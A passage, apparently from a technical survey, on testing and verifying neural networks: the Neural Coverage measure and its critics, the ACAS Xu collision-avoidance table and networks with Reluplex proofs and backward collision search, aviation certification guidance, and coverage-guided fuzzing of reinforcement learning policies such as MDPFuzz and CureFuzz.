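In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accept that existing measures are poor guides to the quality of a test suite, and blame their design. Most reduce a neuron's output to a few states, such as on or off, and treat each neuron separately, although neurons in a layer respond to an input together. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a better measure. For example, it should use the neurons' exact outputs, account for how those outputs vary together, and have no thresholds for the tester to choose.

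Their own measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on covariance. The covariance of two neurons *i* and *j* is

cov(*i*, *j*) = E[(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> − E[*o*<sub>*i*</sub>])(*o*<sub>*j*</sub> − E[*o*<sub>*j*</sub>])],

where *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of neuron *i* and E is the average over the tests. It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output is spread. For a layer *l* with *m*<sub>*l*</sub> neurons, NLC averages the sizes of all the covariances, and then adds up the layers:

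NLC = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1/*m*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>2</sup>) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |cov(*i*, *j*)|.

A suite scores highly if it makes the neurons' outputs vary widely and in related ways.

Nobody knows the true quality of a test suite for a network, so Yuan and colleagues built suites that they thought they could rank. One was the standard set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The other two contained copies of only 100 of those images with random noise added, 100,000 copies in one suite and 10,000 in the other. They expected the standard set to score highest and the smaller set of copies to score lowest. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage that the training data had already reached in a network called ResNet50:

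| Measure | Standard set | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 (percentage points) | 2.15 | 4.54 | 2.52 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 (percentage points) | 8.52 | 28.37 | 26.96 |
| Surprise coverage, distance ratio (buckets) | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The older measures scored the largest suite highest, although it contained only 100 different pictures. NLC ranked the suites in the expected order here and for the other image classifiers and the text network in the study.

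Yuan and colleagues then used each measure to guide fuzzing. Starting from 1,000 test images, the fuzzer repeatedly changed an image, for example by rotating or blurring it, and kept the new version only if it raised the score and stayed within limits on how much an image could change. It ran for 10,000 rounds or six hours. They counted a changed image as an error if the network misclassified it.

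| Guide | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Top-*k* neuron patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

The strongest result in coverage's favour is for NLC, which produced almost twice as many errors as random changes on CIFAR-10 and about one and a half times as many on ImageNet. The ImageNet errors also covered more classes, 732 compared with 595. Neuron coverage found far fewer errors than random changes, mainly because it rejected most of the images. A larger share of the images it kept caused errors, 59% on CIFAR-10 compared with 47% for random changes.

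Unlike the NLC runs, the random runs didn't limit how much an image could change. This should have made errors easier to cause, so it probably doesn't explain NLC's lead. But it weakens another of Yuan and colleagues' findings, that images from the NLC runs looked more realistic than those from the random runs, because random changes within the same limits might have looked just as realistic.

### Trouble with the arithmetic

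Kim and colleagues call the fuzzing experiment properly designed and agree that NLC could be useful for steering a search. But they object that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because its score can fall when tests are added to a suite. In their single-neuron example, outputs of +10 and −10 gave a score of 100, and adding outputs of +5 and −5 lowered it to 62.5.

The delivery drone's two-neuron network shows a related problem. Its four passing tests produced the outputs (0.1, 0.3), (0.7, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0), which give an NLC of 0.038 for that layer. Adding the test that exposes the fault, in which the drone flies on in a strong wind, gives the outputs (0.7, 0.1) and raises the score to 0.043. Repeating the second passing test instead raises it to 0.047. A tester who followed the score would therefore repeat a passing test rather than run the failing one.

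Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower the score, so their result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling each standard test set 20 times and comparing the highest score with the lowest. On CIFAR-10, the lowest was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was 7.5% to 10.42%, so two testers with the same network and images could report scores that differ by about a tenth.

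The lack of an upper limit also makes the scores hard to interpret. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the standard CIFAR-10 test set adds 0.61 to one network's score and 403.95 to another's. Yuan and colleagues do not try to set a maximum, and advise developers to raise the score as high as they can.

NLC is supposed to reflect every layer, but it adds the layers together, and some produce much larger outputs than others. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the score, so a suite could exercise the earlier layers much more thoroughly and hardly change the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately, as coverage tools for programs report each file.

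The formula also discards much of the information in the covariances. Kim and colleagues give two examples with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. Each covariance appears twice in the double sum, so the total is 16 in both cases and NLC is the same. The determinant, which reflects the volume that the outputs occupy, is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. Kim and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it takes longer to compute and would not fix the problems with falling scores or the missing upper limit.

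### Whether adversarial examples should count as faults

Kim and colleagues also reject the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used to show that NLC works. A suite of noisy copies can be as varied as the standard set, at least in its effect on the network. When Kim and colleagues built such a suite from 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the pattern of neuron outputs stayed close to that of the full test set. The pattern differed much more when all 100 images came from a single group of similar ones. The noisy copies may therefore exercise most of what the standard set does, in which case a high score for them is correct.

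The other ranking concerned adversarial examples. Yuan and colleagues treated them as faults and expected a suite of them to have higher coverage than the standard test set. NLC was higher, as expected. For ResNet50, NLC was 1.0 for the standard set, 2.4 for examples from the CW attack and 22.9 for those from PGD. Neuron coverage was higher for the standard set, at 2.15 percentage points, than for the CW examples (0.90) or the PGD examples (1.43).

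Several older measures also gave adversarial examples higher scores, so Yuan and colleagues designed a harder check. They altered 1,000 test images in the style of an attack, but without changing the network's answers. They reasoned that this suite should score below the standard set, which was ten times larger and contained images the network got wrong. Of the measures they tried, only NLC gave the altered images a lower score in every case. They concluded that the others were responding to the unusual alterations rather than to faults.

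Kim and colleagues reply that an altered image can be a good test even if the network still classifies it correctly, because the alteration moves the image closer to the boundary where the network would change its answer. The network may misclassify an image near that boundary after the next round of training. White and Cohen likewise recommended testing programs near such boundaries.

To check this, Kim and colleagues used a tool called DeepCrime to create 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, which are versions with planted mistakes of the kind developers make. The standard test set detected 44 of the mutants. A suite of altered images, none of which had changed the original network's answers, detected 46. A difference of two mutants does not show that the altered images are better tests, but it contradicts the assumption that they must be worse.

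The mutants also reflect a broader definition of a fault, which includes developers' mistakes in a network's code or training settings. Kim and colleagues report that research on coverage for networks has concentrated on adversarial examples and given little or no attention to ordinary images that a network misclassifies. Attacks that carefully alter pixels are a serious security concern, but a network that resists them may still misclassify ordinary images near the boundary between two classes, and no adversarial method is certain to produce those images.

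Kim and colleagues' more basic objection is that coverage and fault finding are different properties, so there is no reason to expect a suite that finds more faults to have higher coverage. In the drone's written plan, for example, a single test at 15% battery exposes the mistyped battery threshold while following only one of the four paths, whereas four other tests can follow every path and all pass. A measure that scored the single test higher would be a bad measure of coverage, even though that test finds the fault.

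A good test suite needs ordinary, boundary and adversarial cases, and coverage can at most indicate whether some of these are missing. To compare coverage measures fairly, Kim and colleagues suggest building a series of suites, each containing the one before and so at least as strong, and checking how much each measure changes. They also recommend testing the measures against many kinds of fault, including mistakes developers have made in training real networks. No comprehensive benchmark of such faults exists yet, so researchers studying whether coverage finds them still have to plant their own.

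## One collision-avoidance policy as a table and as a network

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its policy has existed both as a table of scores for every listed situation and as a set of neural networks trained to imitate that table. The table gives researchers a complete list of answers to compare the networks with, which is rare. Researchers who test image classifiers, for example, have no such list. The table was easy to cover with tests but impossible to read. For the networks, researchers turned from testing to mathematical proof, which found collisions that random simulation would probably have missed.

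### A table with 120 million entries

Every second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

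The designers computed the policy instead of writing it as rules. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation after each advisory and assigns penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. They then used dynamic programming to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation, based on the scores of the situations that could follow.

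Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing entries where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still needed over 2 GB. Older aircraft computers needed a version below about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

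To cover the table, a tester would look up every entry at least once, which would take 33 hours at a thousand lookups a second. When a situation falls between two entries, the system uses the nearest one, so each lookup covers all the situations nearest to that entry. Those situations all get the same scores, just as all the inputs that reach one leaf of the delivery drone's tree get the same action.

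Even checking every table entry separately would not cover the whole system, because an advisory can depend on a combination of entries. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu takes a weighted average of the scores for several situations the aircraft might be in.

A person reading one entry a second without stopping would need almost four years to finish the table. They would also have nothing to compare the entries with, because an optimization produced the scores and no specification lists what they should be. By contrast, anyone with the drone's specification can see that a threshold of 10% should be 20%.

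Julian and colleagues tried turning the table into a decision tree. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations, and a tree of that size is too large for a person to read. A 2.4 MB neural network differed from the table in 2.02% of situations.

### Checking the network against the table

Julian and colleagues ran the network on all 120 million situations, and it disagreed with the table in about 2.4 million of them. These disagreements are not necessarily faults. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was lower with the network (1.27 in 10,000) than with the table (1.55 in 10,000). They think the network did better because its scores change smoothly between entries, while the table's scores jump.

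The network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so it was replaced with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. The first set of 45 had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated version of the table.

Julian and colleagues compared scores and traced part of the problem to a band of situations where the table abruptly penalizes "clear of conflict" to stop an alert from ending too early. The networks could not reproduce this jump. Applying the penalty outside the networks reduced the rate to 1.56, and a further change to the training reduced it to 1.45. Most learned policies lack the kind of complete reference that was clearly useful for comparison here.

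The comparison still leaves gaps because the network's advisory can change anywhere between two table entries, while one lookup gives the table's advisory for every situation nearest to that entry. To cover the network itself, a tester needs a list of its activation patterns, which are the closest counterpart to a program's paths.

### How many patterns the networks could have

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of an early prototype with 45 networks. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, slightly more than the 45 per layer in Julian and colleagues' networks. If each of the 300 neurons could be on or off independently, there would be 2<sup>300</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>) patterns.

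Most of these are impossible, because five inputs cannot control 300 neurons independently. The limit can be worked out one layer at a time:

1. With two inputs, a neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line on a graph of the inputs. Three neurons have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 patterns on paper, but three lines divide the graph into at most 7 regions, so at least one pattern never occurs.
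2. In general, *n* flat boundaries divide a space of *d* dimensions into at most C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*) regions, where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. For three lines on a graph, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.
3. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the sum is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936. Without the limit, 50 neurons would have about 10<sup>15</sup> patterns.
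4. Inside any one of these regions, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the five inputs. The neurons in the second layer therefore also switch along flat boundaries there, and divide the region into at most 2,369,936 pieces.
5. The same is true of each later layer, so six layers have at most 2,369,936<sup>6</sup> patterns, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) credits this limit to Montúfar and proves a tighter one. The tighter limit is the same here, because it is lower only when some layers are small compared with the number of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying one input for each of 1.8 × 10<sup>38</sup> patterns would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> years.

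The true number may be much smaller. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argues that the average number of patterns in networks with random weights grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For this network, that is 300<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. A computer running a million tests a second could test one input per pattern in about a month. But this is a rough average, and a trained network could have more patterns. The tester would also first have to find an input for every pattern.

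One test per pattern would not be enough, because inputs with the same pattern can get different advisories, as in the drone's network. But the formulas for the scores are linear within a pattern, so a computer can calculate whether any input with that pattern gets a wrong advisory.

### Proving a property for every input

The delivery drone's two-neuron network shows how this works. It should never continue in a wind above 12 m/s, which corresponds to *w* = 0.6. To verify this, we look for any input with *w* > 0.6 and a score above 0. The wind neuron *h*<sub>2</sub> must be on, which leaves two cases:

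- If the battery neuron *h*<sub>1</sub> is off, the score is −2*h*<sub>2</sub>. This is always below 0, so the drone stops.
- If *h*<sub>1</sub> is on, the score is *b* − 2*w* + 1. This is above 0 for some windy inputs, such as *b* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.7, so the drone continues when it shouldn't.

These two calculations cover every windy input and expose the fault that the four passing tests missed. If neither case had a solution, we would have proved that the drone always stops in a strong wind.

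Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, applies this idea to larger networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Splitting every neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case could create 2<sup>300</sup> problems. Reluplex avoids most splits by calculating the range of values each neuron can receive. If the range is entirely above or below 0, the neuron can be in only one state. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

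They checked ten properties, including these seven:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all |
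| Intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |

The other three properties, each checked on one network, also held. Across all 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5.

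The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after a turn even when the intruder is far away. People still have to decide which property to prove, and the proof is only as good as that choice.

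Each proof covers every input in its range, including those between the table's entries, but the ranges can be tiny. The property about an approaching intruder applies only at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, out of a possible 60,760. The intruder must also be within about 3.4° of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft near their top speeds. Together, these conditions cover about one forty-millionth of the possible inputs. Another property, that a network should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, applies at all distances, angles and speeds. Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

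Reluplex also used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Researchers still use the 45 networks to evaluate newer tools, as in *MUC-G4* (2025). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

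Even if every advisory satisfies its property, the aircraft may collide, because the outcome of an encounter depends on the series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore tried to prove that the 45 networks would prevent near mid-air collisions throughout an encounter. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

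Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This gives each network a finite list of possible inputs, so it behaves like a table again and a computer can run it on every relevant entry. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 groups.
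2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the situations in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier situations remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active.

If no group can be traced back to a starting point outside the system's range, the rounded system is safe. If one can, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks to see whether the collision still happens.

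Bak and Tran usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder's direction passes from −180° to 180° a few seconds before the collision. The two numbers describe the same direction, but the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision.

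Some of these collisions would have been hard to find with random simulation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also losing vertical separation, the average fell to 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million encounters of this second kind, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second had a collision, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

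These findings are compatible with Julian and colleagues' simulations, in which collisions were slightly rarer with the networks than with the table, because a system can reduce the average risk and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower scenario, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It assumes that sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows advisories exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. It also checks for collisions only once a second.

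The collisions are more worrying because they happen even under these favorable assumptions, and the safety proof is less reassuring because a real intruder may turn. The proof also applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would need to use the same rounding. Bak and Tran suggest that doing so could make certification easier while slightly reducing performance.

### What aviation rules ask for

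Aviation authorities rely partly on code coverage for ordinary software. For level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A neural network's code can meet this requirement with very few tests. All 300 neurons can share one line of code that checks whether a neuron's total is above 0. This check has only one condition, so a single input covers both outcomes if it switches one neuron on and leaves another off. In the drone's network, the test at *b* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.3 does this. A second test at *b* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, where the drone stops, covers the other outcome of the final choice. Both tests pass and MC/DC is complete, but the drone still flies on in a wind of 14 m/s.

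The ACAS Xu table has the same weakness. A few tests can cover the code that looks up an entry while checking only a few of the 600 million numbers, although a tester can at least go through those numbers separately.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore also asks for coverage of the conditions in which a learned system will operate. Under Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, developers must define an operational design domain, which lists the relevant conditions, such as the weather or the amount of blur in a camera image, and their ranges. Experts review the list. Developers must show that their data are complete and representative, and must keep the test data separate from the training data.

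The guidance asks for test data that cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not specify how to demonstrate this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method and applies it to VerticalCAS, a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. The method divides each quantity into intervals and removes combinations of intervals that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. For example, two aircraft that each climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a vertical gap of at most about 1,070 feet in 10 seconds, so a gap of 1,500 feet with 10 seconds left poses no danger. Coverage is complete when every remaining combination contains at least one test.

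This reduced the list by about 60%, and the method shows developers which combinations they have yet to test. But Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a test in every combination does not guarantee correct behaviour. The network may respond differently to another input in the same combination. Running the ACAS Xu networks on all 120 million table entries would count as very thorough coverage by this standard, but it would check each advisory separately and could miss a collision that results from a series of them.

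Regulators want more evidence than code coverage and input coverage. EASA (2026) also lists robustness testing, monitoring in operation and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

The detailed rules are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on a new issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

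Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate document on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, is due in June 2027.

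## Coverage of states and behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

The ACAS Xu collisions resulted from sequences of advisories, and any policy that acts repeatedly can fail this way, including the delivery drone's written plan. Suppose the battery is well charged and the wind switches between 11 and 13 m/s every minute. The drone flies on at 11 m/s and turns for home at 13 m/s, as the plan requires, so a separate test at each wind speed would pass. But the drone goes back and forth until the battery drops below 20% and it has to land without delivering anything.

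A single wrong decision often does no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) took a driving policy that makes ten decisions a second and forced it to steer hard left or right at random moments in ten-second runs. None of 1,000 runs ended in a collision when they changed one decision in a hundred, and 11.5% did when they changed half of the decisions. A test oracle that flagged every unusual decision would mostly report mistakes that the car recovers from.

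Testers of these agents therefore judge whole runs. A test is a starting situation, and the oracle checks whether the agent crashes at any point after it. Neuron coverage is incomplete for this purpose because it records which neurons the inputs activated but not the order of the inputs. Two runs that pass through the same situations in a different order get the same score, even if only one ends in a crash.

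### Neuron coverage and reward in Mountain Car

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, receiving a numerical reward after each action. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) examined whether neuron coverage is associated with higher reward. Their task was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with an engine too weak to climb straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The car loses a point for every step and gains ten for reaching the top of the right-hand hill, and a run ends after 200 steps at most.

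They trained two deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. They tracked cumulative neuron coverage, the share of neurons that have been active at least once since the start. They also measured neuron coverage at individual steps and correlated it with reward.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
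| Test runs that reached the top | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The network with higher coverage in training was less successful in testing, but with only two networks this would happen half the time by chance. The correlations are also with reward, so they don't show whether a test suite with higher coverage exposes more failures.

Trujillo and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to exploration, because an agent that tries many actions activates more neurons but wastes steps. Exploration probably explains little of the correlation, since under their settings the agents acted mostly at random for only about the first dozen of 1,000 training runs. They call the study preliminary and ask for larger ones. The study gives no reason to use neuron coverage on such agents, but it is too small to rule the measure out. *Bridging the Gap Between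 Models in RL* cites later evidence that raising neuron coverage may be harmful when testing these policies.

### Counting states and actions

Testers can instead count the situations that an agent has met. A state is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed in Mountain Car. If a tester divides the range of each number into 50 intervals, or bins, they form a grid of 50 × 50 = 2,500 cells. State coverage is the share of these cells that the agent has visited.

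The number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty variables with 10 bins each give 10<sup>30</sup> cells. If every run visited 1,000 new cells and a computer completed a million runs a second, visiting them all would take about 32 trillion years. Many of the cells may be physically impossible, and nobody knows how many.

The coverage score depends heavily on bin size. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three testing tools on a policy in CARLA, a driving simulator. With 5 bins per variable, the tool with the best coverage reached 8.0% of the cells. This fell to 3.4% with 10 bins and 0.01% with 100.

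Shorter lists are possible if testers count each variable separately, as DeepGauge does for neurons:

| Measure | What it counts | Targets for 2 variables in 50 bins | Targets for 30 variables in 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid state coverage | combinations of bins that the agent has visited | 2,500 | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Multisection state coverage | bins that each variable has reached by itself | 100 | 300 |
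| State-boundary coverage | values below or above each variable's range in training | 4 | 60 |
| Action coverage | actions that the agent has taken | 3 in Mountain Car | depends on the agent |

These lists are short enough to complete but easy to satisfy. Fifty states along the diagonal of the Mountain Car grid reach all 100 sections while visiting only 2% of the cells. Some boundary targets may be impossible to reach, because the simulator caps the car's speed and no test can exceed a cap that training has already reached. Action coverage is the easiest to satisfy, since a car that rocks its way out of the valley has already used two of its three actions. None of the four measures records the order of events, so the drone that flies back and forth would add no coverage after its first turn.

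*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) makes the grid manageable by compressing each state to two numbers with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar states close together. The score is the share of occupied cells on the resulting map. Kusari calls it "pseudo-coverage" because a higher score is better but 100% doesn't mean that testing is complete. However, t-SNE draws a new map for each batch of runs, so the same state may land in different cells in different batches.

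Kusari used the idea to improve training. On a pole-balancing task, starting runs in unexplored situations or close to starts that had earned high rewards raised the score by 19.5% and the reward per run by 42.3%, averaged over 50 repetitions. Kusari didn't count failures, so the experiment doesn't show that the measure helps a tester find them.

### How MDPFuzz chooses its next test

Pang and colleagues' tool, MDPFuzz, estimates how unusual a run is compared with earlier runs and uses this to decide which starting situations to build on. It has no list of targets. It needs only the states and total reward of each run, so it works on any policy, even one the tester cannot inspect.

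The obvious way to measure novelty is to compare each new run with every earlier one, but this took 157 seconds per run once there were 3,000 to compare. MDPFuzz relies on a shortcut. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the likelihood of a whole run can be built up from pairs of neighbouring states:

*p*(run) = *p*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>)/*p*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>)/*p*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) × …

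Each fraction is the chance of moving from the current state to the next. Suppose that half of all states seen so far are of type A and a quarter are of type B. Of all pairs of consecutive states, 40% are A followed by A, 10% are A followed by B, and 1% are B followed by C. The chance of moving from A to A is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the chances of moving from A to B and from B to C are 0.2 and 0.04. The run A, A, A scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, while A, B, C scores 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.004, so the second run is much more unusual.

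Real states are continuous, so MDPFuzz estimates densities instead of counting types of state. It uses two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of states. These models describe where data lie by adding up several bell curves. Scoring a run takes about a quarter of a second, regardless of how many runs came before.

The search works as follows:

1. Generate random starting situations for two hours and run the policy from each.
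2. Move each start slightly, run the policy again and record how much the total reward changes. This is the start's sensitivity.
3. Pick a start at random, favouring those with high sensitivity.
4. Change it slightly, check that it is still valid, and run the policy.
5. If the agent crashes, save the start as a failure.
6. If it doesn't crash, keep the new start for further changes if the run earned less reward than the one it came from, or if its density is below a threshold, usually 0.01.
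7. If the density was below the threshold, update the two models so that similar runs will look familiar.

In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new run has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps its starting state. After MDPFuzz updates its density estimate, the same run would have a density of 0.048. MDPFuzz then keeps the starting states of similar runs only if those runs lower the reward.

MDPFuzz ran for 12 hours on each of five policies and found 598 starting states that led to crashes. Two of the policies drove cars in CARLA, one was the network version of ACAS Xu, and the other two controlled a walking robot and a team of agents that must reach landmarks without colliding. Retraining on the failures removed 79% of the crashes. Pang and colleagues also reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than a version that did not use novelty, which would mean that coverage guidance works.

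### The same tool without coverage guidance

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) checked this result in two ways. The version without novelty still gives priority to sensitive starts and keeps those that lower the reward, so we call it the reward-only version.

They first ran the original code and found several bugs. In the landmark game, for example, the program stored each run's final situation instead of its starting one, so many later tests began where an earlier run had already finished or crashed. After they fixed the bugs, the reward-only version found more failures on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. In the landmark game, they could reproduce Pang and colleagues' result only when they left in at least one of the bugs.

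This comparison gave both versions the same amount of time, which favours the one with less to calculate. On every task but CARLA, the reward-only version needed less than half the time to run as many tests as MDPFuzz. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore wrote both versions again from the published description and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks, so that speed no longer mattered. They also added random testing, which Pang and colleagues had not tried:

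| Comparison | Result over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Reward-only version against MDPFuzz | at least as many failures on all seven; 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA |
| Both versions against random testing | more failures on six; a tie on Lunar Lander |

MDPFuzz's coverage guidance did not help, even without counting the computation it requires. One possible reason is that MDPFuzz keeps unusual runs in which the agent did well and then tests variations of them. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other settings, and none made the guidance worthwhile.

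Most of the reported densities were either close to zero or extremely large, because the formula multiplies about 100 fractions for a run of 100 steps. If each fraction is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 14,000. Thresholds of 0.01 and 1 therefore separate the runs in much the same way, and the score is a poor measure of how unusual a run is.

The results support using reward to guide a search, at least when the goal is to find as many failures as possible. But in CARLA and the landmark game, random testing appeared to find a wider range of failures, while both versions of the tool concentrated on a few clusters. A hundred crashes from nearly identical starts may have one cause, as may a group of similar misread images. Searching by small changes also has a limit. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, the failures were clustered, which should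 have helped both versions, yet they did no better than chance.

### Searching for states that are hard to predict

He and colleagues' own tool, CureFuzz, measures novelty more cheaply. It uses two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to predict the first one's output for every state that the agent visits. For a state *s*, the novelty is

‖*T*(*s*) − *P*(*s*)‖<sup>2</sup>,

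where *T* is the fixed network's output and *P* is the prediction. The error is small for familiar states, because the second network has practised on similar ones, and large for unfamiliar states. CureFuzz averages it over the run. It then favours starts that combine high novelty, low reward and a large change in the final state after a small change at the start. In MDPFuzz, by contrast, novelty affects only which starts to keep.

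He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for 12 hours on the same five policies, with and without the novelty term, alongside MDPFuzz and G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce new tests. These are the average numbers of crashes over five repetitions:

| Policy | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 | 120 | 158 |
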